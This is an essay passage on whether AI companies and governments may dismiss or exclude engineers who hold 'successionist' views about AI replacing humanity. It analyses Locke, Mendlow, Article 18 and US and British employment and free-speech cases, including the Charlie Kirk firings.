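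If someone offered the AI researcher who was "okay with" human extinction a million dollars to change his mind by midnight, he might badly want to change it, and he could say he had. But the money would not be evidence about the moral worth of machines.

Jonas Proast, an Oxford chaplain, soon objected that force can work indirectly, by making people consider arguments that they would otherwise ignore. Locke replied with three more defences of toleration. Three centuries later, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made a similar objection in *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution* (1988), calling Locke's argument "inadequate and unconvincing". He argues that people cannot believe at will, but they can decide what to read, whom to listen to and how hard to think about it, and their beliefs depend on those decisions. A government that burns heretical books may not convert any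 heretics, but it may prevent their grandchildren from encountering the heresy. Waldron also complains that Locke asks whether persecution makes sense for the persecutor, when the more important question is what it does to the victim.

Other scholars think Waldron misread Locke. *Lockean toleration and the victim's perspective* argues that Locke was making a psychological point, that persecution usually fails because its victims react badly to it. According to *Locke and the politics and theology of toleration*, the claim that force cannot instil belief is only a supporting argument in his theory.

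Whatever Locke meant, Waldron is probably right about how pressure would work in an industry. If every major AI company dismissed anyone who posted what Michael Druggan posted, few of the people dismissed would change their minds, and some would become more stubborn. But students who hoped to work at those companies might stop reading about worthy successors, and after ten years the opinion could be rare among AI engineers. So if persecution is wrong only because it fails, these dismissals would not be wrong.

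Locke's argument also applies only to penalties meant to convert people. A company that keeps successionists away from its most powerful models doesn't need them to change their minds, and neither does a critic who only wants to condemn them.

If belief is involuntary, penalizing people for their beliefs might still be unfair, since it seems wrong to blame people for what they cannot help. Mendlow isn't persuaded. He says you will resent someone who thinks you are miserly and dishonest because of your ethnicity, and you won't forgive them any sooner if they insist that the prejudice is ingrained. The fairness argument is also only an argument against blame, and an eligibility rule can exclude people without blaming them. Chief Justice Warren would have let a legislature keep people who have seizures away from dangerous machinery, even though they can't help having them.

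### Locke's exception for atheists

Near the end of *A Letter concerning Toleration*, Locke excluded atheists from toleration. He wrote that promises and oaths "can have no hold upon an atheist", and that taking away God, "though but even in thought, dissolves all". One of the most famous defences of freedom of belief therefore includes a penalty for thought alone.

Locke's main reason for refusing to tolerate atheists was that society depends on people keeping their promises, and he thought that someone who did not believe in God had nothing to hold him to his word. This is an early form of the argument from fitness, meaning the judgement, reliability and commitments that a post requires, though Locke was asking who was fit to live in society at all. Someone could argue in the same way that an engineer who thinks a machine's interests might outweigh everyone else's can't be trusted to keep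 the machine contained.

Locke wrongly predicted how atheists would behave because he overlooked some of the reasons people keep promises, including habit, affection, pride and fear of their neighbors' disapproval. An AI company could easily make the same mistake about successionists, since an engineer who admires future machines may also care about his colleagues, his contract and his children.

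The modern argument is stronger in one respect, though. A successionist who believes that humans have a duty to step aside may have a positive reason to break his word, while an atheist merely lacks one reason to keep it. The modern argument can also be much narrower, because it concerns a few jobs, whereas Locke's would have made atheists unfit even for ordinary trade on credit.

Locke was more generous toward other "practical opinions". He would tolerate them, even if partly mistaken, as long as they did not "tend to establish domination over others" or put a church beyond the reach of the civil law. Scott Alexander's view would pass, since he rejects any successor that takes the world by force. The view that nobody may resist a superior machine, even one that threatens people, looks like support for domination. But a hostile official could find a tendency to domination in most political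 programs, so how well the rule protects people depends on who applies it.

### Looking into people's minds

The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen warned that if the law punished every improper thought, "all mankind would be criminals". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a search for people with criminal intentions would require "vast incursions into individual privacy and liberty".

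Life would be intolerable if the state punished every bad thought, but Mendlow thinks this is a poor argument for never punishing any. He points out that life would also be intolerable if the state punished every unkind act, yet we still punish murder. A state could ignore nearly all bad thoughts and punish only the rare one that was dangerous, wicked and provable.

A person's thoughts can sometimes be proved. U.S. federal law makes it a crime to carjack someone with intent to cause death or serious injury. In 1999 the Supreme Court held that a carjacker has this intent even if he hopes not to hurt anyone and would do so only if he had to. The evidence of intent in that case seems to have come entirely from an accomplice, who testified that the defendant would have used his gun if a driver had given him a "hard time". Prosecutors did not have to show that he had taken any step towards shooting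 anyone. Druggan published his opinions under his own name, which is better evidence of what he thinks than the accomplice's testimony was of the defendant's intent.

The difficulty of inspecting minds does little to protect people who volunteer their beliefs, but it helps those who keep quiet, because somebody would have to question or watch them to find out what they think. An employer or government that penalized only the people who spoke up would be penalizing candor as much as belief. To be consistent, it would also have to seek out people who held the same beliefs privately.

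Shaheed (2021), then the United Nations' independent expert on freedom of religion or belief, reports in *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief* that many states intercept telecommunications, monitor internet traffic and compare the results with social media posts and government records. China reportedly analyses people's behavior and biometric data to find "unhealthy thought" before anyone acts on it. Shaheed also describes laws that allow people to be convicted of preparing or looking at extremist material without proof that they did anything comparably serious.

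### Mendlow's argument from mind control

Duff defends the ban on punishing thoughts by appealing to autonomy. He thinks the state should treat someone who intends to commit a crime but hasn't begun as a person who can still be moved by good reasons, so it may argue with him or warn him but not punish him. Mendlow replies that when the evidence leaves no doubt that someone will go ahead, giving him the benefit of the doubt "seems naïve". The state might even respect him more by assuming he means what he has decided.

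Mendlow therefore combines two principles to find a reason against policing thought that would hold even for thoughts that are dangerous, wicked and provable.

Under Mendlow's Enforceability Constraint, the state may punish a type of wrongdoing only if it may, at least in principle, use force to stop people doing it. Police may take untaxed cigarettes from a seller and lead a bomb-maker out of his laboratory, so the constraint allows the state to punish both. The words "in principle" matter because force is sometimes excessive. Mendlow imagines a man making methamphetamine in a treehouse whom the police could stop only by cutting down the tree and paralyzing him. They must not do that, but only because he has a right not to be paralyzed. He has no right to make methamphetamine, so the state may punish him later.

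The other principle is a right of mental integrity, a right against direct and forcible interference with one's mind. Police may question someone who intends to commit a crime, plead with him, follow him and stand ready to stop him, but they may not secretly gas him until he gives up the idea. Mendlow imagines a device that could detect malicious intentions very accurately and remove them without doing any other damage. He thinks the state would still wrong people by using it on them merely because their intentions were bad.

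Mendlow argues that the state may not punish thoughts because it may not forcibly remove them for being wrong. He considers such punishment an indirect form of mind control. He finds the same idea in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on possessing obscene material at home and said that the American constitutional heritage "rebels at the thought of giving government the power to control men's minds".

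*Brennan-Marquez on The Power to Punish* (2019) agrees with Mendlow that the power to punish and the power to control are connected, but argues that the connection runs the other way. If so, the state might need the power to punish an activity before it could control it, and a ban on mind control would not by itself imply a ban on punishing thoughts. Mendlow admits that he has not fully justified either principle, and mainly tries to show that American law already relies on both.

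Wallace-Wolf (2021), in *Think Again*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the link. He argues that people have a basic moral interest in thinking, and that part of thinking is believing whatever seems warranted to you, even when it isn't. The law should therefore protect beliefs whether they are "true and laudable or false and odious". This reasoning suits successionism, since a successionist may have reached his view by following an argument, and someone who could follow arguments only to approved conclusions would hardly be thinking.

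Mendlow allows exceptions. He accepts that the state may sometimes interfere with a mind to protect the public, as when a prison forces antipsychotic drugs on a dangerous inmate. He also sees no barrier in principle to detaining people for their thoughts alone if the state could show that nothing less intrusive would keep the public safe, though he doubts it ever could. An AI company or a regulator would find this especially hard to show about a successionist, because it could instead require two people to approve every release or take away his access to the models, without detaining him.

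Mendlow's argument in *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes* (2020) also does not rule out punishing crimes that someone commits because of a belief. If an engineer leaked a dangerous model out of successionist conviction, a court could punish the leak. Mendlow argues only that the court should not treat the engineer's state of mind as a separate wrong.

### Article 18

International law protects inner belief more strongly than almost anything else. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, guarantees freedom of thought, conscience and religion. States may limit the outward expression or practice of a belief, but only by law and when necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or other people's rights. They may never interfere with the belief itself, even in a public emergency. A government that sincerely feared human extinction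 therefore could not forbid people to be successionists, though it could restrict their actions.

Shaheed identifies four possible elements of freedom of thought. People have a right not to reveal their thoughts, not to be punished for them, and not to have them altered by coercion or manipulation. States may also have a duty to create conditions in which people can think freely. The protection against punishment applies even when the punisher has guessed the thought correctly. It covers thoughts on every subject, including ones that the authorities find offensive, so it covers successionism whether or not successionism resembles a religion.

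The practical value of these protections is less certain. With one possible exception, the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, had never considered freedom of thought in cases where claimants alleged a violation of it. It had analyzed those cases under other rights. States may have found it easy to promise never to interfere with thoughts because they could not see them. Some states still break that promise. In 2020, 21 countries criminalized abandoning a religion, and 12 of them allowed the death penalty for it.

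### Schwimmer and Girouard

The United States once refused citizenship to Rosika Schwimmer, a Hungarian-born pacifist, over a belief she could hardly have acted on. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Schwimmer*, an official form asked whether she would take up arms to defend the country, and she answered that she "would not take up arms personally". The Supreme Court upheld the refusal six to three in 1929, reasoning that pacifists were liable to lack the attachment to the Constitution that the law required of new citizens.

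When the Supreme Court denied citizenship to the pacifist Rosika Schwimmer in 1929, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes pointed out in dissent that she was a woman over fifty and that the army would not have let her fight. The majority answered that a pacifist could still influence other people, so its real objection was to her opinions. Holmes replied that the Constitution's most important principle was free thought, including "freedom for the thought that we hate", and that it should apply to people seeking admission to the country as well as those already in it.

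Justice Holmes's dissent in *United States v. Schwimmer* (1929) defended "freedom for the thought that we hate." Kozinski (2017), in *Our Proudest Boast*, remarks that this was not one of Holmes's more famous dissents, yet the Supreme Court quoted it in 2017 when describing the proudest boast of its free speech law. By then the Court was using the phrase to defend the right to express hateful ideas.

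In *Girouard v. United States* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Schwimmer* by five votes to three. James Girouard had religious objections to bearing arms but was willing to swear allegiance and serve in the army as a noncombatant. The Court decided that the naturalization statute allowed him to become a citizen. This was the outcome Holmes had favored in *Schwimmer*, but the Court did not rule that the Constitution forbids Congress to consider an applicant's beliefs.

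The Court judged fitness differently in the two cases. In *Schwimmer* it took a person's belief as evidence that she lacked a general quality, attachment to the Constitution. In *Girouard* it asked what the law required of a citizen, and found that a man who wouldn't shoot could still meet those requirements. An AI company worried about a successionist could similarly ask whether he would follow its security rules even if he thought the model deserved its freedom.

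### Speech, jobs and beliefs that wrong people

Critics of Druggan might accept the argument so far but say that it doesn't apply to him, because he was dismissed for what he posted, not for what he thought. Article 18 does protect expression less than belief. But Shaheed observes that the two influence each other, since people develop their thoughts by voicing them, and a person who can think whatever he likes but never say it does not have much freedom.

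It also matters whether the penalty was for the post itself or for a belief it revealed. If xAI objected to cruelty towards a parent, it objected to something Druggan did, and it should have treated an equally cruel post about football the same way. If xAI objected to employing an engineer with that belief, the post was only evidence of it, and calling the dismissal a response to speech doesn't answer the case against policing thought.

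Others say, correctly, that nobody is owed a particular job, and xAI would not have wronged Druggan if it had never hired him. But someone with no right to a benefit can still have a right that others not withhold it for certain reasons. A restaurant that owes nobody a job wrongs an applicant if it turns her away because of her race, and Holmes thought the government had refused Schwimmer citizenship for a bad reason, even though she wasn't owed it. The dispute is about whether belief is one of those reasons.

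A more radical objection is that beliefs can wrong people by themselves. Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, argues that if I believe you are a bad tipper because of your race, I have wronged you, even if the statistics support me and you do tip badly. On this view, people owe one another something in how they think as well as how they act. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* replies that we should separate a belief from the things around it, such as the acts it leads to and the attitudes that come with it, and that these may be what wrongs people.

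Basu's argument fits successionism badly. She and the philosopher Mark Schroeder describe one person wronging another through what she believes about him, and a successionist need not believe anything about anyone in particular. *If beliefs can wrong, when do they do so?* proposes extending the idea to beliefs about groups, which might include beliefs about humanity. But unlike a racist, who holds a low opinion of some people and exempts himself, a successionist belongs to the group he would see replaced. He may not even hold a low opinion of humans, and may only think that something else could matter more.

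Druggan's reply to the parent comes closest to what Basu has in mind, because it concerned a particular person's love for a particular child. Even there, much of the wrong seems to be in saying it to the parent. If the belief did wrong someone, that would justify resentment and perhaps a demand for an apology. It would not show that anyone may impose a penalty, since Mendlow grants that some thoughts are culpable wrongs and still concludes that the state must not punish them.

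### Whether private employers are bound

The argument was made against rulers, and parts of it do not apply to companies. Mendlow limits his to criminal punishment and says that lighter penalties may be permissible where punishment is not. His link between force and punishment has no obvious counterpart at work, because a manager may dismiss an employee for lateness but may not force him out of bed to prevent it.

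Shaheed goes further than Mendlow, writing that "non-State actors" can also violate freedom of thought by punishing people for their thoughts, and that the Human Rights Committee has treated restrictions on access to employment as a form of coercion. But the Covenant binds states, and it reaches companies only through the laws that states pass. Restricting someone's access to employment is also more than declining to employ him. Only a joint refusal by all of the few companies that build the most advanced AI would come close to that, and Mill's worry about social tyranny fits such a refusal much better than a single dismissal.

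The principle that a person's thinking is theirs to govern also applies to private employers, but as a moral reason that other reasons can outweigh. It weighs heavily against questioning staff about the future of humanity, or dismissing a quiet, careful accountant because his manager finds his philosophy disgusting. It weighs less when an employee can release a dangerous model and his beliefs give him a reason to do so. The company can then say that it is trying to protect the model rather than control his thinking, and he can fairly ask it to show that the danger is real and that nothing milder than dismissal would address it.

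## What employment law protects

An engineer can fairly ask his company to show that his beliefs make him dangerous, but in most of the United States the company doesn't legally have to. The constitutional ban on viewpoint discrimination, which means treating people worse because of the opinions they hold or express, applies only to government. The First Amendment limits Congress, and the Fourteenth extends that limit to states, cities, public schools and public universities. A government laboratory that dismissed someone for successionism would therefore have to defend the dismissal under the Constitution, but a private company such as xAI would not.

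### Government employees

An Illinois school board dismissed Marvin Pickering, a high school teacher, for writing to the local newspaper to criticize how the board raised and spent money. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled for Pickering. Some of his figures were wrong, but he had not made the errors knowingly or recklessly, and the board had not shown that the letter interfered with his teaching or the running of the schools.

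Judges still use the test from that case. They ask whether the employee spoke as a citizen on a matter of public concern, and if so, they weigh the employee's interest in speaking against the government's interest in providing an efficient service. A post about whether AI should replace humanity would easily count as a matter of public concern, so the dispute would be over how to weigh the two interests.

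The U.S. Supreme Court's *Rankin v. McPherson* (1987) is the most useful guide here. Ardith McPherson was a 19-year-old probationary clerk who typed court papers into a computer in a Texas constable's office. In March 1981 she heard on the radio that someone had shot at President Reagan. She complained to a co-worker, apparently her boyfriend, about cuts to welfare, and added, "If they go for him again, I hope they get him." Another employee overheard, and the constable fired McPherson.

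The Court ruled for McPherson by five votes to four. The constable admitted he had not asked whether her remark disrupted the office. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that how careful employees must be about what they say depends on their authority and public accountability. McPherson had no confidential, policymaking or public role, so her private remark posed little danger to the office's work. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, agreed with the constable's lawyer that no police agency should have to let an employee "ride with the cops and cheer for the robbers".

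The reasoning about McPherson's minor role would not help an engineer who could copy or release a government's most powerful model, because he would have the kind of authority that she lacked, though it would help a receptionist at the same laboratory who had posted the same thing. But a minor role does not always protect an employee. Marshall cited, apparently with approval, a ruling that a sheriff could dismiss a clerk who had announced on television that he recruited for the Ku Klux Klan.

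The Court also did not decide how far hoping for a death makes someone unfit for a job, which is the question that matters most for a successionist. It did not have to, because the constable's lawyer told the justices that the constable had not dismissed McPherson on the ground that her remark showed bad judgment. A laboratory that dismissed a successionist would almost certainly argue that his belief made him unfit.

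### Dismissals after the killing of Charlie Kirk

Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, was shot dead at a Utah university on 10 September 2025. Public employers across the country then dismissed staff who had mocked or criticized him online. In *Why would someone post that?*, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group that supports dismissed employees in court, counted at least 46 resulting lawsuits a year later. Of these, 29 were still active, 16 had settled and one was closed. The known settlements totaled more than $4 million.

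Lauren Stokes has fared worst of the plaintiffs. She was an executive assistant at the University of Mississippi who managed a vice chancellor's calendar and travel. On the evening Kirk was killed, she reposted a statement comparing people like him to Klan members and saying she had no prayers to offer him. She deleted it after four and a half hours and apologized, but the university fired her the next day. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Yet Again with the Heckler's Veto in a Government Employee Speech Case* (2026) reproduces much of the opinion, in which the judge found that the post had disrupted the university, which had cancelled a student phone bank, sent police to patrol near her office and diverted her colleagues to monitoring the reaction.

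Stokes's job was at least as minor as McPherson's, so it is hard to explain the different results by rank. The difference is that thousands of strangers saw Stokes's post. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who discusses the opinion, says lower courts often let public employers dismiss someone whose speech has caused enough outrage, although the government generally may not fine or jail a speaker because listeners are angry. He suspects that judges see the employee as a bad bargain for the public, and he points out that allowing these dismissals rewards people who organize outrage.

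Lawyers call this a heckler's veto, and FIRE asks the federal appeals court to reject it in Stokes's case in its *Unopposed Motion of Amicus Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026). In October 2026, while her appeal was still being briefed, Stokes argued that the chancellor had given in to public pressure, according to Mississippi Today's *Former Ole Miss employee disputes university’s claims of disruption* (2026).

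Other judges have demanded better evidence. Phillip Hook, an art professor in South Dakota, kept his job under a temporary court order, although his university said it had received hundreds of critical calls and messages. An Iowa school district tried to dismiss a teacher, Melisa Crook, citing parents' complaints, possible withdrawals of pupils and a police presence. The judge temporarily blocked the dismissal because outside anger alone was not evidence that the school couldn't do its work.

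FIRE noticed that the only plaintiffs to win early relief, Hook and Crook, were also the only two still employed when they sued. Everyone who asked a court for quick reinstatement after being fired lost. This probably reflects the rules on emergency orders more than the merits of the cases, since judges are less willing to reverse a dismissal than to delay one, and a court can award lost wages later. An employee who eventually wins may still spend a year or more out of work.

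A Florida wildlife agency fired Brittney Brown, who had monitored shorebirds there for seven years, after she reposted a joke that whales cared about Charlie Kirk's shooting exactly as much as he had cared about children being shot. In November 2025 a judge refused to order her immediate reinstatement because she had not yet shown that her interest in speaking outweighed the agency's interest in its credibility and operations, as Bloomberg Government's *Scientist Fired for Kirk Post Loses First Court Bid for Rehiring* (2025) reports.

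A supervisor had sworn that the agency received "hundreds of citizen contacts" about Brown, but her lawyers obtained the records and found about 50 emailed complaints. A bear hunt the year before had drawn more than 4,000, and the agency held it anyway. The judge struck the false claim from the record and ordered the agency to pay legal fees, though he said the correction would not have changed his earlier ruling. The agency settled for $485,000 shortly before the trial date, according to *State settles with biologist it fired over Charlie Kirk-related post* (Waagmeester, 2026).

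The firing most similar to McPherson's will probably be settled without a ruling. Jeffery Schroeder, a fire lieutenant in Toledo, Ohio, wrote "Wish the guy was a better shot" on a news outlet's Facebook page, and the city fired him. IBTimes UK's *Firefighter Sacked Over Charlie Kirk Shooting Comment Wins Job Back* reports a proposed settlement that would restore his rank and pay him more than $200,000, according to his lawyer. Schroeder had a weaker case than McPherson because he commented in public and held a senior post, yet he seems likely to do nearly as well.

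Settlements like his show that dismissals are expensive to defend, but they don't show that judges would have found them unlawful. When a Florida school board reinstated Matthew Theobald, a history teacher, in November 2026, one member said she had voted for it only to avoid further legal costs. In that case, however, an administrative judge concluded that the district had not proved that Theobald's posts affected his ability to teach, according to WQCS's *Suspended Martin County teacher reinstated more than year after controversial comments* (2026).

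Florida also tried to discipline a teacher, Kelly Brock-Sanchez, through her license. She had posted that Kirk's obituary was a "close second" to the one she had hoped for, and her school received more than 800 emails. In October 2026 an administrative judge recommended dropping the case, mainly because the state had wrongly called her Facebook page public. The education department doesn't have to follow the recommendation, according to CBS News' *Judge recommends dismissing misconduct case against Florida teacher*.

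Judges disagree even about how clear the law was. The judge in Stokes's case gave the chancellor qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier rulings had made the violation clear. A judge in Florida let a college employee sue her former supervisor, holding that Supreme Court rulings had given "fair warning" against dismissing people for private speech without evidence of disruption, according to the ACLU of Florida, which supports her.

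The Kirk cases are only moderately encouraging for a successionist in a government job. If few people noticed his post, his employer would have to explain how it affected the work, and Theobald's case suggests that this can be hard. But the argument for human replacement can enrage millions of people overnight, and his rights might then depend on how many of them complained to his employer.

### What private employers may do

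Under at-will employment, the default in every US state except Montana, a private employer may dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason, and employees may leave just as freely. A contract or union agreement can replace this default. Without one, a company can dismiss an engineer for his opinion on free will or his taste in music, unless a law forbids that particular reason.

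The Legal 500's *West Point Prof's Suit Tests Public Employee Speech Limits* (2026), a note for employers, lists laws that might protect employees' speech: state and local statutes, whistleblower and civil rights law, labor law, and the doctrine that dismissals must not violate public policy. Federal labor law, for instance, protects employees who join together to discuss pay or working conditions. It would not help Druggan, because his posts were about the moral standing of future machines.

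The Constitution can still matter at a private company if the government causes the dismissal. Peter Souders, a former engineer for a Coast Guard contractor, says that federal officials saw his posts about Charlie Kirk and told the company to take him off its Coast Guard work. The company then fired him because it had hired him only for that work. He sued the government in November 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Contractor Sues DHS Over Kirk Social Media Post Termination* (2025) reports. In September 2026 a federal judge let his First Amendment claim go ahead, according to RadarOnline's *Coast Guard Contractor Fired Over Charlie Kirk Posts Scores Legal Victory* (2026).

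The judge has not decided whether Souders's account is true. But many AI companies sell to the government, and an official who told one of them to remove a successionist could face the same kind of claim. If the company removed the person on its own, the official would not be liable, even if the company had guessed what he would like.

### Religion, and beliefs that work like one

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It does not mention political or philosophical opinion. A successionist who claimed its protection for his view would have to show that the view counts as a religion.

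A technologist would not need to believe in a god to claim religious protection under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. In *United States v. Seeger* (1965), a case about conscientious objectors to military service, the Supreme Court accepted a sincere belief that fills the same place in a person's life as God does for a believer. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, follows *Seeger* in treating moral or ethical beliefs as religious if people sincerely hold them "with the strength of traditional religious views". Its guidance excludes social, political and economic philosophies, as well as personal preferences, however strongly people hold them.

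*Peterson v. Wilmur Communications* (2002) shows how far this protection can reach. Christopher Peterson belonged to the World Church of the Creator, whose creed, Creativity, has no god and teaches that whatever is good for white people is the highest virtue. He supervised a staff that included people who were not white. After a newspaper interviewed him about his church, his employer demoted him and cut his pay, saying his staff could no longer trust him to judge them fairly.

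A federal judge ruled for Peterson because Creativity functioned as a religion in his life and the company had demoted him for believing in it, not for anything he had done to his staff. The ruling does not bind other courts, and an employer could still discipline a supervisor who acted on such beliefs. Oddly, though, an American supervisor may have more legal protection for an organized racist faith than Richard Sutton would have for his remark that human replacement might be OK, if Sutton worked for a private company.

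Title VII also excludes some beliefs and situations. One provision leaves employers free to act against members of the Communist Party of the United States. Congress passed it in 1964, a year before the Supreme Court ruled for Archie Brown, the Communist docker. The provision probably raised less constitutional difficulty than the statute in Brown's case because it only declined to protect Communists from employers, while that statute barred them from certain jobs.

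Another provision of Title VII lets an employer refuse someone a job if they don't meet the requirements that a federal security program sets for it. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that reviews federal dismissals may not review the merits of a decision to deny a security clearance. So if a government withdrew an engineer's clearance because of a religious form of successionism, his employer could remove him from secret work, which may include the most sensitive AI projects, and he would have very little to argue under Title VII.

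### State laws on politics and speech

Some states protect political activity as well as religion. California's Labor Code forbids employers to make rules that stop employees from taking part in politics or that control their political activities. It also forbids them to threaten employees with dismissal to make them adopt or abandon a course of political action. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the state's Supreme Court interpreted "political activity" to include supporting a cause as well as a candidate. It held that people who said openly that they were gay and argued for equal rights could be engaging in political activity.

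New York's law is narrower. It protects off-duty political activity, but only running for office, campaigning for a candidate, or raising money for a candidate, party or political advocacy group. It also protects lawful recreation such as sports, hobbies and reading. If an employee claimed that posting on X was a hobby, a court might reasonably answer that the employer had objected to what he said, not to the hobby. The law also does not protect activities that conflict materially with the employer's business interests.

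Connecticut goes furthest of the three. It lets employees sue a private employer that disciplines or dismisses them for exercising the free speech rights they have against the government. The speech must concern a matter of public interest and not substantially interfere with the employee's work or working relationships. This is similar to applying *Pickering* to private companies. If Druggan had done the same job in Connecticut, he would have had a plausible claim, though the company could argue that colleagues no longer wanted to work with him.

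### Britain and the European Court of Human Rights

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 protects employees and job applicants from discrimination because of any religious or philosophical belief. The leading test comes from *Grainger plc v Nicholson* (2009). Tim Nicholson, head of sustainability at a property company, said that it had made him redundant because of his views on climate change. The Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals in workplace disputes, held that a conviction about climate change and the duties that follow from it could qualify. It set out five conditions for a belief:

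- The person must genuinely hold it.
- It must be a belief, and not just an opinion based on the information available at present.
- It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behavior.
- It must have a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
- It must be worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity and not in conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

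*Forstater v CGD Europe* (2021) left judges little room to use the fifth condition to exclude beliefs they find repellent. Maya Forstater, a researcher, lost work at a think tank after writing that sex is biological and cannot change. The appeal tribunal held that a belief fails the condition only if it resembles Nazism or totalitarianism, or espouses violence and hatred in the gravest of forms. A belief can meet the condition even if it offends or shocks many people.

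In *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal considered how far an employer may object to the way someone expresses a protected belief. Kristie Higgs, who worked with pupils at an English secondary school, had shared Facebook posts attacking the teaching of same-sex marriage and gender identity to young children. The school dismissed her after a complaint.

The court held that an employer discriminates unlawfully if it dismisses someone merely because it or a third party objects to a protected belief that the person has expressed. The employer may act if the person expressed the belief in an objectively objectionable way, but its response must be proportionate. Higgs's dismissal was disproportionate because, although some of the language in the posts was insulting, she had not written most of it, and the school had no evidence that she would treat any pupil badly.

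The European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings bind the United Kingdom and Germany among others, has decided two cases about unpopular politics at work. In *Vogt v. Germany* (1995), a state school had dismissed Dorothea Vogt, who taught French and German, for her activity in the German Communist Party, which was legal. Nobody had criticized her teaching or shown that she tried to influence her pupils. The court ruled for her by ten votes to nine, noting that her post involved no security risk in itself. The narrow margin and the point about security suggest that an official with access to dangerous material might well have lost.

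In *Redfearn v. the United Kingdom* (2012), Arthur Redfearn drove disabled passengers, most of them of Asian origin, for a private company in Bradford. His supervisor, also of Asian origin, had nominated him for an award. The company dismissed him when he won a council seat for the British National Party, a far-right party that then admitted only white members. He had not worked there long enough to claim unfair dismissal.

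The court held by four votes to three that the United Kingdom had violated his freedom of association. It said that he should have been able to ask a tribunal whether his dismissal was justified, but it did not say that the company was wrong to dismiss him. Parliament then removed the minimum period of service for claims of dismissal over political opinions or affiliation.

### When a job may require a belief

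Both countries allow an employer to make a protected characteristic a condition of certain jobs. Such a condition determines who is eligible without blaming those it excludes. An American employer may require a particular religion only if the requirement is "reasonably necessary" to the normal operation of the business. In *Kern v. Dynalectron* (1983), a Texas judge accepted that a company could require the helicopter pilots it sent to Mecca to be Muslims, because non-Muslims who entered the city faced beheading under Saudi law. The rule concerned where the pilots flew, and the company offered the plaintiff a different job.

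British law calls this an occupational requirement. The employer must show that the requirement is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, given the nature of the work. Because the Equality Act treats the lack of a belief like a belief, a laboratory could try to argue that certain jobs require people who are not successionists. Keeping a dangerous model secure is plainly a legitimate aim. Proportionality would be harder to show, since the laboratory would have to explain why milder precautions would not be enough.

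In the United States, an employer needs this defense only if successionism counts as a religion. Otherwise it can refuse to hire the applicant.

### An engineer in California

Suppose an AI company in San Francisco fires an engineer for two posts like Druggan's, a short reply to a parent and a longer argument about AI. The engineer has no written contract limiting dismissal, and no government official pressured the company.

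His constitutional claim would fail because the company is not the government. He could also cite a section of the Labor Code that mentions lawful conduct outside working hours, but California courts have read it as a way to enforce rights established elsewhere, so it does not protect all such conduct. A claim that the dismissal violated public policy would have to rest on a policy in a statute or constitutional provision that applied to the company, so it would probably succeed or fail along with his other claims.

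He could bring a religious claim, though it would probably fail. His view concerns ultimate questions, such as what gives a being moral worth and what humanity is for, but courts often look for a comprehensive system of belief with practices or institutions of its own. In *Friedman v. Southern California Permanente Medical Group* (2002), a company withdrew a job offer from a vegan who refused a vaccine grown in chicken embryos. A California appeals court held that his veganism was a sincere moral conviction but not a religious creed. An engineer with an argument about moral arithmetic would face the same objection.

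A successionist whose belief is religious might have a stronger claim. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google, founded a church called Way of the Future, devoted to a godhead based on AI. A sincere member could rely on *Peterson*, and an employer that dismissed the member would need to show that it had acted on the member's conduct, or that accommodation would impose a substantial cost. The law would then treat the member differently from someone who held the same opinion about humanity's future but did not worship AI.

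The political claim has the least certain outcome. Our engineer could cite the *Gay Law Students* case and argue that he was supporting a cause, and that the company was using the threat of dismissal to keep its staff from supporting it. The claim would be stronger if he had urged Congress not to restrict AI, or had joined a group that campaigned against restrictions. Telling a parent "Selfish tbh" looks more like an insult than a political act. The company would say that it objected to the cruelty, or to the damage to its reputation, and that it had no policy on anyone's politics. He would then have to find evidence that politics was the real reason, perhaps in the managers' messages.

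Musk's reported comment on Druggan's departure, "Philosophical disagreements", would help show that the company objected to Druggan's belief. That would do little to support a legal claim, though, because a California employer may dismiss someone over a philosophical disagreement unless the philosophy is a religion or a political cause.

### The same engineer in London

In London, the same two words might be his best evidence. If he showed facts from which a tribunal might infer that the company had dismissed him because of a protected belief, the company would have to prove that it hadn't.

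He would first need to satisfy *Grainger*. A forecast that AI will replace people would probably be no more than an opinion based on present information. His belief that moral worth depends on intelligence and emotion, whatever a being is made of, looks more like the convictions that tribunals have accepted. In *Casamitjana v League Against Cruel Sports* (2020), a tribunal held that ethical veganism was a protected belief, although a similar conviction had failed in California. The company might question whether a few posts on X show enough seriousness and cohesion, so it would help him to show that he had held and thought about the view for some time.

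The company would focus mainly on the fifth condition, arguing that someone who thinks nobody may stop a machine that threatens people has no respect for others' right to life. His lawyer would cite *Forstater* and point out that he, like Druggan, had denied wanting extinction and had never called for violence. I expect that milder forms of successionism, such as one that requires human consent, would meet the condition. A belief that people have a duty to help a machine kill everyone should fail, because it would endorse violence on the largest possible scale. His posts fall between these, and a tribunal could rule for either side.

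If the belief qualified, the tribunal would have to consider the two posts separately under *Higgs*. The long one states his belief, and the company could not lawfully dismiss him merely because readers hated it. The short one was a callous thing to say to a parent. The company could fairly object to its manner, but would still have to show that dismissal was proportionate. A tribunal would probably consider the tone, how many people were likely to see the post, whether he seemed to speak for the company, and whether a warning or an instruction to delete it would have been enough. Higgs won even though she worked with children, but she had not addressed anyone so cruelly.

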